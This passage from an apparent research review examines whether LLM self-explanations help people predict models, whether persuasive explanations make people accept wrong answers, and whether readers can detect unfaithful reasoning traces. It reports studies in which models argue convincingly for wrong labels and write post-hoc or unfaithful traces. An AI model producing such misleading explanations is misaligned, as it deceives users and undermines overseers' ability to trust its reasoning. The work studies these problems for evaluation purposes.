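Suppose an explanation is tested with five follow-up questions and implies an answer to four of them. If the model gives the implied answer to three of those four, precision is 75%. If the average similarity between the four questions is 0.3, generality is 0.7. An explanation can be precise without being general. "Muslims do not eat pork" helps a reader predict the model's answers to a narrower range of questions than "people do not eat meat" does, even if the model's answers always match it.

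On StrategyQA, the precision of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations ranged from 77% to 84%. Guessing yes or no at random would already score 50%, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers would predict the model's answers without the explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. The measure can at least detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers forced a model to justify an answer it hadn't chosen.

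They also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. For each question, they compared four explanations, with each of two models writing one before answering and one after. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012 (Pearson) and 0.021 (Spearman). Different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.388 and 0.376, so the plausibility ratings were not just noise.

This is the most direct evidence that a well-rated explanation may be no better for predicting a model, but noise in the data could have hidden a weak correlation. Agreement between annotators shows only that the plausibility ratings are not pure noise. The precision scores are also noisy, because each depends on a handful of follow-up questions, and noise in either measure would pull the correlation towards zero. A strong correlation would probably still have shown up. Chen and colleagues conclude that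 training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

### Large gains in confidence and small gains in accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) made the missing comparison by asking 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

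With 100 questions of each of seven types, this is a net gain of about 15 correct predictions in 700. If people changed 100 predictions, for example, an imbalance at least that large between corrections and new errors would happen by chance about one time in seven. Because everyone saw the explanation in the second round, part of the rise in confidence may come from seeing the question again.

The gains varied with the type of follow-up question. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the follow-up added background facts, but fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

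The participants' notes help explain why confidence can exceed accuracy. Some people found a criterion in the explanation, applied it to the new question and got it right. Others relied on a detail that had no bearing on the model's answer. One noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would answer that police officers are in danger. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic. Overall, they still interpret their results as evidence that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour. The study didn't ask people to rate the explanations, but someone who feels much more confident after reading one will probably rate it well.

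### Evidence that self-explanations help

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In a typical pair, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then reads about another patient who differs in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol. It predicts the first model's answer for this second patient, once with the explanation and once without it.

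If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that explanations deliver. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so its NSG is 34.7%. All 18 models had a positive NSG, ranging from 11% to 37%.

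To check whether any sensible explanation would help, whoever wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. This is good evidence that a model's explanation contains some information specific to that model. But the substitute explanations still gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. Models that give the same answer may have the same reasons, in which case a substitute explanation could be largely accurate. It may also help by correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the model to change its answer when it doesn't. Explanations cut this kind of mistake by about a third to a half.

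*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern in questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading Llama-3-8B's reasoning trace made a judge model 24 percentage points more accurate at predicting that model's other answers, and an average of 18 points more accurate at predicting other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help in predicting any competent model.

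The same study gives a reason to be wary of ratings that reward good prose. The judge's accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points when a stiff template reported which sentence had most influenced the model, but by only about 2 points when another model turned the evidence into a single fluent sentence. The rewriting may have dropped useful detail, but a rater asked about grammar and readability would probably prefer the fluent sentence.

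All of these gains are for models that predict other models. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They gave judge models only a description of a classification task and the category names, with no explanations or examples of the target model's answers. The inputs were balanced, so always giving the gold label would score 50%. The judges scored over 70% on several datasets, so they reproduced at least 40% of the target model's errors. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

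When Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", the judges could no longer solve the task directly. But the best-scoring explanation then merely revealed which category each label stood for. The judges were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, so stronger models may use explanations better.

Results for people can be very different from results for model judges. In Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 and 15 percentage points for two judge models, but by only 2 for people. Part of that difference may come from how often the judges gave a guess, which the study recorded separately. Still, when the study compared one judge's yes-or-no predictions with people's, they matched only about 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues had no human predictors and collected no ratings. Their results show that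 explanations can contain useful information about a model, but people might not be able to use it or tell which explanations have it.

### Predicting a model and knowing its reasons

If an explanation gives the actual reason for a model's answer, a reader should be able to apply that reason to a new input and predict the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore treat better predictions as a measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness and usefulness for prediction are related, but an explanation can have one without the other.

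The model that answers No to practically everything explained its answer for Gadahn and Arcandor by the difference between a person and a company. If the follow-up sentences are all about companies, a reader who believes this explanation will predict No and be right every time, so the explanation will have perfect precision even though it is unfaithful. A single follow-up such as "Marilyn Monroe was also known as Norma Jeane" would expose the problem, because the reader would expect Yes.

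More varied follow-up questions make the test stronger, but some false explanations can still pass. For example, a model might look for "Inc." or "Ltd" after a name but explain that it checks whether the name belongs to a company. If every company in the test has one of these endings and no person does, the explanation will predict the model's answers perfectly, even though it misdescribes how the model reaches them.

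A faithful explanation can also fail to help. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a printout of all the numbers inside a model, which is perfectly faithful but useless for prediction. The reader's beliefs may also differ from the information the model relies on. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks but wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer No when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, while a reader given this faithful explanation will expect Yes. Some models also vary their answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a predictor given Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%.

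A failed prediction is therefore most informative when the explanation states a clear rule and it is clear how the rule applies to the new input. Mayne and colleagues describe such a case, in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

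## Can a convincing explanation make people accept a wrong answer?

People who use a model's answer often can't check it themselves and have little except the explanation to judge it by. A convincing explanation helps them if the answer is right and harms them if it is wrong. A study that pools right and wrong answers can't separate the two effects.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

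Suppose people judge 200 answers from a model, 100 right and 100 wrong, without knowing which are which. One group sees only the answers, a second also sees explanations in style A, and a third also sees explanations in style B.

| | Answer only | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-acceptance) | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| All answers accepted | 55% | 75% | 55% |
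| Discrimination | 10 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| False trust | 45% | 47% | 36% |

Let R be the share of right answers that people accept, W the share of wrong answers that they accept, and q the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Then

discrimination = R − W

false trust = qW / (qW + (1 − q)R)

accuracy of people's judgments = (1 − q)R + q(1 − W)

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Style A is more persuasive than style B, but it persuades people equally of right and wrong answers. Style B doesn't change how many answers people accept in total, but it helps them much more because they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Researchers who only counted how many people the explanations convinced would choose style A.

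Accuracy can be misleading too, because it depends on how often the model is wrong. With half the answers wrong, style A leaves accuracy at 55% and style B raises it to 65%. If only 10% were wrong and people behaved in the same way, accuracy would be 59% without explanations, 75% with style A and 69% with style B. Style A would have the highest accuracy without helping anyone notice a mistake, because accepting more answers raises accuracy when most of them are right. Its false trust would also fall from 47% to 9% because fewer answers would be wrong.

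### Science problems that most readers couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to check the answer. High-school graduates judged the model DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

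The study had five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace instead. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was right. The last group saw DeepSeek V3's arguments for and against the answer.

The main results include precision, P, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is R. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures determine over-acceptance:

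W = R × (1 − P) / P

With the answer alone, for example, R was 60.9% and P was 53.3%, so W is 60.9 × 46.7 / 53.3, or about 53%.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 44% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 44% |
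| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

(The paper also reports over-acceptance directly. Those figures differ from the ones derived here by up to about a point and a half, and put traces at 54.0% and the answer alone at 54.2%.)

In a study by Palod and colleagues, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2 points at most. One-sided explanations raised them by 14 and 5 points. These figures hardly support the paper's conclusion that both "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". False trust was highest when people saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute in a footnote to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to conditions at random, so the other groups presumably knew just as little. If anything, the explanations gave those groups a basis for judging the answers.

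There is also too little data to conclude the opposite, that traces are safe. Each condition produced only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if we treat these as independent, the difference in over-acceptance between showing traces and showing the answer alone is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction.

Every significance test in the paper uses arguments on both sides as the reference, so no other type of explanation is tested against the answer alone. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with arguments on both sides (p = 0.017). The odds of a correct judgment were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone as with arguments on both sides (p = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the paper's 15 comparisons. The results suggest that arguing both sides is safer than arguing one,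 but they don't show whether a one-sided explanation is worse than none.

In the same study, a researcher who chose explanations by how helpful participants found them would have picked the kind with the highest over-acceptance. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. For one-sided explanations, 83% said yes, the highest share, even though a different model had written them afterwards. Reasoning traces had the lowest share, at 56.5%. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

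### Two studies with opposite results

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of indiscriminate persuasion. In it, 320 people read a table of facts about someone and predicted either whether that person's income was above a threshold or whether they would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

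People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), but their average accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would explain why accuracy barely changed. If 70% of predictions are right and acceptance of both kinds rises by 5 points, accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. Explanations in an extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them overdone.

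Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and paid them for each correct answer. ChatGPT-5's answers were right on six questions and wrong on four. With 20 students in each condition, the results were:

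| | Accuracy | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Recovery means choosing the correct option when the AI has chosen a wrong one. It isn't simply the opposite of over-acceptance, since a student can reject the AI's answer and pick another wrong one. Still, the model's explanations helped students both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which persuasion alone could not have done. Students who read them also did better than the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Each condition had only twenty people, but the gain in accuracy was large and statistically significant (p < 0.001). Even with the explanations, students failed to correct more than half of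 the AI's mistakes.

### Whether readers can check the argument

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare the explanation for a wrong answer with the question and find the flaw. The predictions about students and incomes are different because the facts in the table don't settle the answer. If the model predicts that a student passed and explains that she has few absences and wants to go to university, those are sensible reasons to expect a pass even if she failed, so there may be no flaw for a reader to find.

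The science problems fall in between, because a wrong solution contains a mistake but many participants couldn't have found it. Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they could solve it. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, one-sided explanations raised accuracy from 47% to 61%. Among those who said they couldn't, accuracy rose only from 47% to 51%. This fits the idea that explanations help mainly by giving people something to check. Reasoning traces fit it less well, since they helped both groups by a similar amount (to 62% and 59%).

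People don't always catch a wrong answer even when they can see all the evidence, though. Cohen and colleagues also used visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either text or a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, much as it did when people read GPT-4's explanations before predicting its answers. In a larger experiment with 100 students, those who read the AI's written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of its mistakes. That was the lowest rate of any group, but the groups did not differ significantly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers found it hard to match a verbal argument to shapes.

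The models' instructions may matter as much. The researchers asked the model to explain the best choice for the puzzles, but to write one or two sentences about every option for the LSAT. So when ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong LSAT option, it still wrote about the right one, and a reader could compare the two. This is similar to giving arguments for and against, which had the lowest over-acceptance in the science study.

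Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Isolating one would require an experiment that varied both whether readers saw an explanation of one option or of every option, and whether they could check the answer.

### When readers already know the answer

Showing people arguments for and against an answer may be harmful if they can already tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday questions from two datasets and had people rate the plausibility of the gold answer and a randomly chosen wrong answer to each, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Raters saw GPT-4o's argument for the answer they were rating, its argument against, or both. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study.

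An argument in favour of an answer raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other, but lowered that of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect speakers not to say more than necessary, so defending something obvious makes it seem less certain. The gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on one dataset and from 1.9 to just over 1.0 on the other. With arguments both for and against an answer, the gaps were still only 1.0 and 1.5.

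Some of this could come from the change of raters between the two studies. But it fits a result in the science study, where people who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone and 61.5% when they also saw arguments for and against it. The groups were small, so the difference could be partly due to chance. People who can't tell right answers from wrong ones have a lot to gain from an explanation, but those who already can have little to gain, and a clever argument may persuade them to change a correct judgment.

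Prior knowledge can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 participants 40 answers each to exam-style questions, ten right and 30 wrong, all with explanations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on. Average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones when it was based mainly on the explanation, compared with 5.76 and 4.47 when it was based on their own knowledge.

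That comparison is less clear than it looks, because participants gave their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who spotted a mistake would naturally credit their own knowledge, so the mistakes people missed would be left among the judgments they said they based on the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the study when they warn that persuasive explanations may make people worse at detecting errors, but no one in the study rated an answer without an explanation, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them. It does show that people can trust explanations of wrong answers about as much as explanations of right ones. Fan and colleagues found that the most trusted explanations tended to combine a neutral tone with citations, statistics or formal proofs, while people usually trusted flattering explanations less.

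### Arguments that change the question

A model can defend a wrong answer without stating anything false about the text. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues asked several models to argue for wrong labels. In one natural language inference example, the premise is that two young boys in shorts and sandals throw pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the hypothesis is that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. The gold label is entailment.

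GPT-4's explanation for the label "neutral" was that the hypothesis is accurate but leaves out details such as the boys' clothes. Both points are true, but "neutral" doesn't mean "incomplete". The explanation can convince only a reader who doesn't know or has forgotten what the label means. The true statement that "both sentences are about alternate names" can mislead a newcomer to TACRED in the same way.

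Ajwani and colleagues call this effect "adversarial helpfulness". To measure it, they took everyday questions and picked a wrong answer to each that seemed only slightly worse than the right one. Crowdworkers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading an explanation. Average ratings rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

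The starting scores differ by up to 0.78, more than any of the increases, even though people gave them before reading any explanation. If the three groups rated the same answers, as seems likely, the raters must have differed a lot. The study had no right answers for comparison, and the models were instructed to be convincing and not to admit that another option was possible. The results therefore show that models can make a wrong answer more convincing on request, but not how often this happens when a model explains its own mistake.

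### What to change in a rating study

The easiest improvement is to report ratings separately for explanations of right and wrong answers. If the two groups score equally well, readers can't use a high rating to judge whether an answer is right. Researchers can do this with ratings they already have if the sample contains enough wrong answers.

A new study should include many wrong answers, ideally about half of the answers shown. These should be the model's real mistakes, with the explanations it gave for them. Researchers should first check the gold labels for these items, because some apparent mistakes are likely to be errors in the labels.

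Raters should make a decision as well as give a score. In relation extraction, they could read the sentence, the label definitions and the model's answer, then accept that answer or choose another label. They should not see the gold label. Paying them for each correct decision would give them a reason to read carefully. It also helps to ask them beforehand how well they know the task, because the same explanation may help a newcomer and mislead an experienced rater.

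Some raters, assigned at random, should see only the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise recommend comparing decisions made with explanations to decisions made with no explanation or a basic one. The main test should compare discrimination in the answer-only group with discrimination in each group that sees explanations. A study would need about 375 independent judgments of wrong answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-acceptance from 54% to 64%. That is nearly four times as many as in the science study, and the number would be higher if each person judged several answers.

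## Can a reader tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers can tell when a rater has accepted a wrong answer by checking the gold label. Datasets have no comparable record of what led a model to its answer, so a rater who mistakes an unfaithful explanation for a faithful one may never find out. Some researchers therefore oppose asking people about faithfulness at all. Others think unfaithful explanations often contain signs that a careful reader can spot.

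### The argument against human judgement

Jacovi and Goldberg make the case against asking people in a few lines. With its unstated first step added, the argument runs:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, one has to compare it with the model's real reasons.
2. People who need an explanation don't know the model's real reasons. "If they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary."
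3. People therefore can't make the comparison. If someone asks them to, they will judge plausibility instead.
4. For the same reason, people can't write reference explanations for a test of faithfulness, because they don't know what a faithful explanation would contain.

They argue similarly that scoring explanations against gold labels favours those that reach the right answer in a way that makes sense to a person. This scoring would reject a faithful account of a mistake, such as the "known as" explanation for Gadahn and Arcandor.

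Jacovi and Goldberg also reject measuring faithfulness by how well people do a task with the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasons. Similarly, the much higher LSAT scores of the students who had ChatGPT-5's explanations show that the explanations were useful, but not that they were faithful.

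The second step of the argument is too strong, because people can know some of a model's reasons without knowing all of them. A researcher who has trained a model to rely on a planted clue can mark down any explanation that leaves the clue out. But the researcher is using knowledge about the model that an ordinary rater, who has only the text, lacks.

That rater, like any reader, cannot always be right, because two models can write the same explanation even though it is faithful for only one of them, as the Gadahn and Arcandor example showed. Readers could still do better than chance if unfaithful explanations tend to look different from faithful ones.

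### Visible signs of unfaithfulness

Suppose a model writes that the relations differ because Gadahn is a person and Arcandor is a company, and then answers Yes. The explanation contradicts the answer, so something other than the stated reason probably produced the answer. A rater can notice this without knowing anything about the model.

How much such a sign helps depends on how often it occurs in faithful and unfaithful explanations. Suppose 300 of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful, and the sign occurs in 40% of the unfaithful ones and 10% of the faithful ones. It appears in 120 unfaithful and 70 faithful explanations, so an explanation with the sign has a 63% chance of being unfaithful. Of the 810 explanations without it, 180 are unfaithful, or 22%, which is not far below the original 30%. The sign is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but its absence is only weak evidence of faithfulness.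 The 40% and 10% are invented, and researchers could measure the real rates only if they had another way of knowing which explanations are unfaithful.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, made the fullest attempt to label faithfulness by visible signs. They accept that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning but hold that unfaithfulness "often leaves observable traces". One of the two works they cite for this, by Jacovi and Goldberg, argues that people can't judge faithfulness. They collected 1,183 reasoning traces from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology.

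Two experts labelled the traces in three rounds. They first worked independently and noted how confident they were. They then discussed every case where they disagreed or felt unsure and tried to persuade each other. In the last round they checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they still couldn't settle.

During the discussions they arrived at eight signs of unfaithfulness. Four of these are supposed to show that the model settled on an answer first and justified it afterwards:

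- It argues mainly for the option it chose.
- It gives little or no analysis of the other options.
- It revises earlier conclusions to fit the answer.
- It expresses confidence without giving support.

The other four are supposed to show that the reasoning doesn't really lead to the answer:

- It skips necessary steps.
- It reverses a conclusion without explanation.
- It gives weak or irrelevant reasons.
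- Most of its steps are incoherent or irrelevant.

Skipped steps were the most common sign, at about a quarter of the total, followed by one-sided argument at about a fifth.

Agreement on the final labels was very high, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.97 in the four subjects. That is expected after two people have discussed their differences and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve, and it doesn't show that the signs reveal what happened inside the model.

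One labelled trace shows the difficulty. The question asked what "coma" originally stood for, with "Cessation Of Motor Activity" among the options. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and correctly concluded that it didn't originally stand for anything. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". But the reasoning can be read as consistent, since a Greek word for deep sleep isn't an abbreviation. Even if the argument were muddled, it might still accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

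### Why wrong answers got more unfaithful labels

The annotators' labels depended strongly on whether the model's answer was right:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 189 | 204 | 52% |

The difference could come from the models. A model that can't work out an answer may guess and then write something to support the guess. Shen and colleagues suggest that this happens especially when models lack knowledge of the subject, but their counts give that idea little support. When the answer was wrong, the annotators called 54% of the traces unfaithful on misconceptions and biology, where knowledge matters most, and 49% on logic and algebra.

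The difference could also come from the annotators. Their instructions said that a trace with factual or logical errors can still be faithful, but most of the eight signs are faults in an argument, and faulty arguments often lead to wrong answers. If a model jumps to a conclusion and its trace contains the same jump, the trace is faithful even though it skips a step. An annotator who notices a mistake may also look harder for other faults. One model, asked for an ethnic group that loves dancing, considered all four options in turn and chose the Irish. The recorded answer was that there is no group in which everyone loves dancing. The annotators called the trace unfaithful and gave the reason that it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

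The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could. Researchers could give two groups of annotators the same traces, telling one group that the answers are right and the other that they are wrong. Any difference in their labels would then come from the annotators.

### Judge models that read for faithfulness

Shen and colleagues compared the human labels with the results of eleven automatic methods. Two were baselines, random guessing and a score for fluency. Five changed the reasoning or the order of the options to see whether the answer changed, and two tracked the model's probabilities. The last two used a judge model to check the trace, either step by step for errors or as a whole for faithfulness.

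The judge that assessed the whole trace had the highest F1 score in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. On logic and algebra, its kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.30 to 0.67. The judge that looked for errors mostly agreed less with the labels, which is some evidence that the annotators weren't simply marking mistakes. Deleting steps and checking whether the answer changed did far worse on logic, with kappas from −0.08 to 0.15.

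A judge model should agree with the annotators whether or not the signs they look for have anything to do with the explaining model's reasons, because its instructions describe post-hoc and spurious reasoning in much the same terms as the annotators' definitions, and it reads the same text. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the judge detects unfaithfulness better than deleting steps does. Deleting steps tests the explaining model's behaviour, so it could be right where the labels are wrong. Shen and colleagues leave to future work whether the signs match what happens inside a model.

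They also suggest that stronger models write more deceptive traces, because the judge's F1 scores were often lower for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini than for the two smaller models. Part of the drop occurs because F1 tends to be lower when there are fewer unfaithful traces to find. On algebra, random guessing scored 37 and 41 on traces from the smaller models but only 10 and 14 on traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

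### Guessing which steps mattered

A better test of readers compares their judgements with something measured in the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) did this for single sentences in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They argue that a reasoning trace can explain an answer only if the reader can tell which sentences influenced which. Goldberg also co-wrote the argument against human judgement.

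The researchers took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 easy maths problems. To test what a target sentence depended on, they removed one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again with random variation switched off. If the new version had a different meaning, they counted the target as depending on the removed sentence. A judge model rated the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and left out the scores in between.

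Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions each. Every question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and the target depended on only one of them. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin if the sentence it depended on were missing. The best scorers earned a bonus.

Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody reached 50%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, nor did those with a science background or more experience of AI. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% for Qwen3's. Qwen3's below-chance score suggests that something in its traces led people to the wrong sentence.

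One of the questions suggests what that might be. The problem is about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The second is the right answer, though the restatement looks like the obvious choice. The model writes the same target without the restatement because it can still get the 60 metres from the problem itself, but when "let me break this down" is removed, it starts planning what to find first.

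This test therefore identifies sentences that steer what the model writes next, but it can miss information that appears in two places. Someone who chose the restatement might be right that the model used it the first time. The results show that people can't predict the effect of removing a sentence, which is a narrower failure than misunderstanding the model's reasoning altogether. It still matters for faithfulness, because a person who reads the trace as an argument will treat "let me break this down" as filler, even though it changed what the model wrote next.

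Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace affected the final answer, and tested judge models instead of people. At each point in a trace, they had the model continue from there 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original. If V is that share before a step and Q is the share after it, the step's importance, which they call its advantage, is

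A = Q − V

In one trace on a geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look equally important in the text. The chance of its final answer didn't change when it wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup". Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, so the quantity A was 0.42.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in their main test qualified. They asked judge models to rate the steps, and scored each judge on how well its ratings ranked consequential steps above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02. Even a perfect judge couldn't reach 1, because 50 continuations give only an estimate of each step's effect. To find a realistic ceiling, they used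 half of the continuations to predict the labels from the other half.

The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of the ceiling on problem sets like those used to train the other judges, and one-sixth of it on a new set. Judges that Du and colleagues trained for the task did better, but mainly on traces ending in a wrong answer, where they scored 0.28 to 0.30 on the familiar problem sets, about half the ceiling. On traces ending in a right answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64.

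The gap may exaggerate how well the judges understood the wrong answers. When the small models in this study went wrong, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, so a judge could do fairly well by flagging the end of the trace. In about half of the wrong traces by models that weren't in "thinking" mode, a single step accounted for at least half of the rise towards the wrong answer. This is some evidence that Shen and colleagues' annotators had noticed something real, because if a wrong answer appears suddenly at the end, the text before it may well fail to explain it. But the models and questions were different, so these results don't show how much of the 52% was due to the annotators.

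Importance in this sense also differs from faithfulness. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model working out a logical expression may need to evaluate one part before it can get the answer. If it would almost certainly evaluate that part anyway, writing the step down doesn't change the chance of the answer, and A is zero. A trace could therefore be entirely faithful without containing any consequential steps. A high chance of the right answer at the start also doesn't mean that the model has already reached that answer, because each of the 50 continuations includes new reasoning.

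The study shows that these judges miss much of a step's effect on the answer when judging from the text. The judges were fairly small models, and the untrained ones improved with size, so larger ones might do better. But larger models had little advantage among the trained judges. Neither this study nor Levy and colleagues' applies to explanations written after the answer.

### High plausibility before and after training

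If people could see faithfulness in the text, their ratings should change when an explanation fits the model better. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained models to improve one property related to faithfulness, which they call self-consistency. They estimated how much each word of a question influenced the model's answer and how much it influenced the explanation the model wrote afterwards. Self-consistency is the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates, so it is high when the words that mattered most for the answer also mattered most for the explanation.

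For each question, the researchers had the model write five explanations and trained it to prefer the most self-consistent one to the least. On ECQA, the average correlation for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations from the original and trained models on a three-point scale. The average rating was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after.

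Admoni and colleagues used these ratings only to check that training hadn't spoiled the explanations, and they state that human annotators can't assess self-consistency directly. The ratings are weak evidence that people would miss an improvement, because the improvement was small and an average of 2.92 out of 3 could hardly rise. The first average is more informative, because raters gave nearly full marks to explanations from models whose answers and explanations had rather little in common by this measure.

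The measure is uncertain, however. When Admoni and colleagues estimated the influence of words by a second method, the average correlation before training was 0.43 instead of 0.18. The two methods ranked the same explanation as the best of five only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. So a low correlation by one method doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, and the students' high ratings don't show which method is right.

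### Other properties called "faithfulness"

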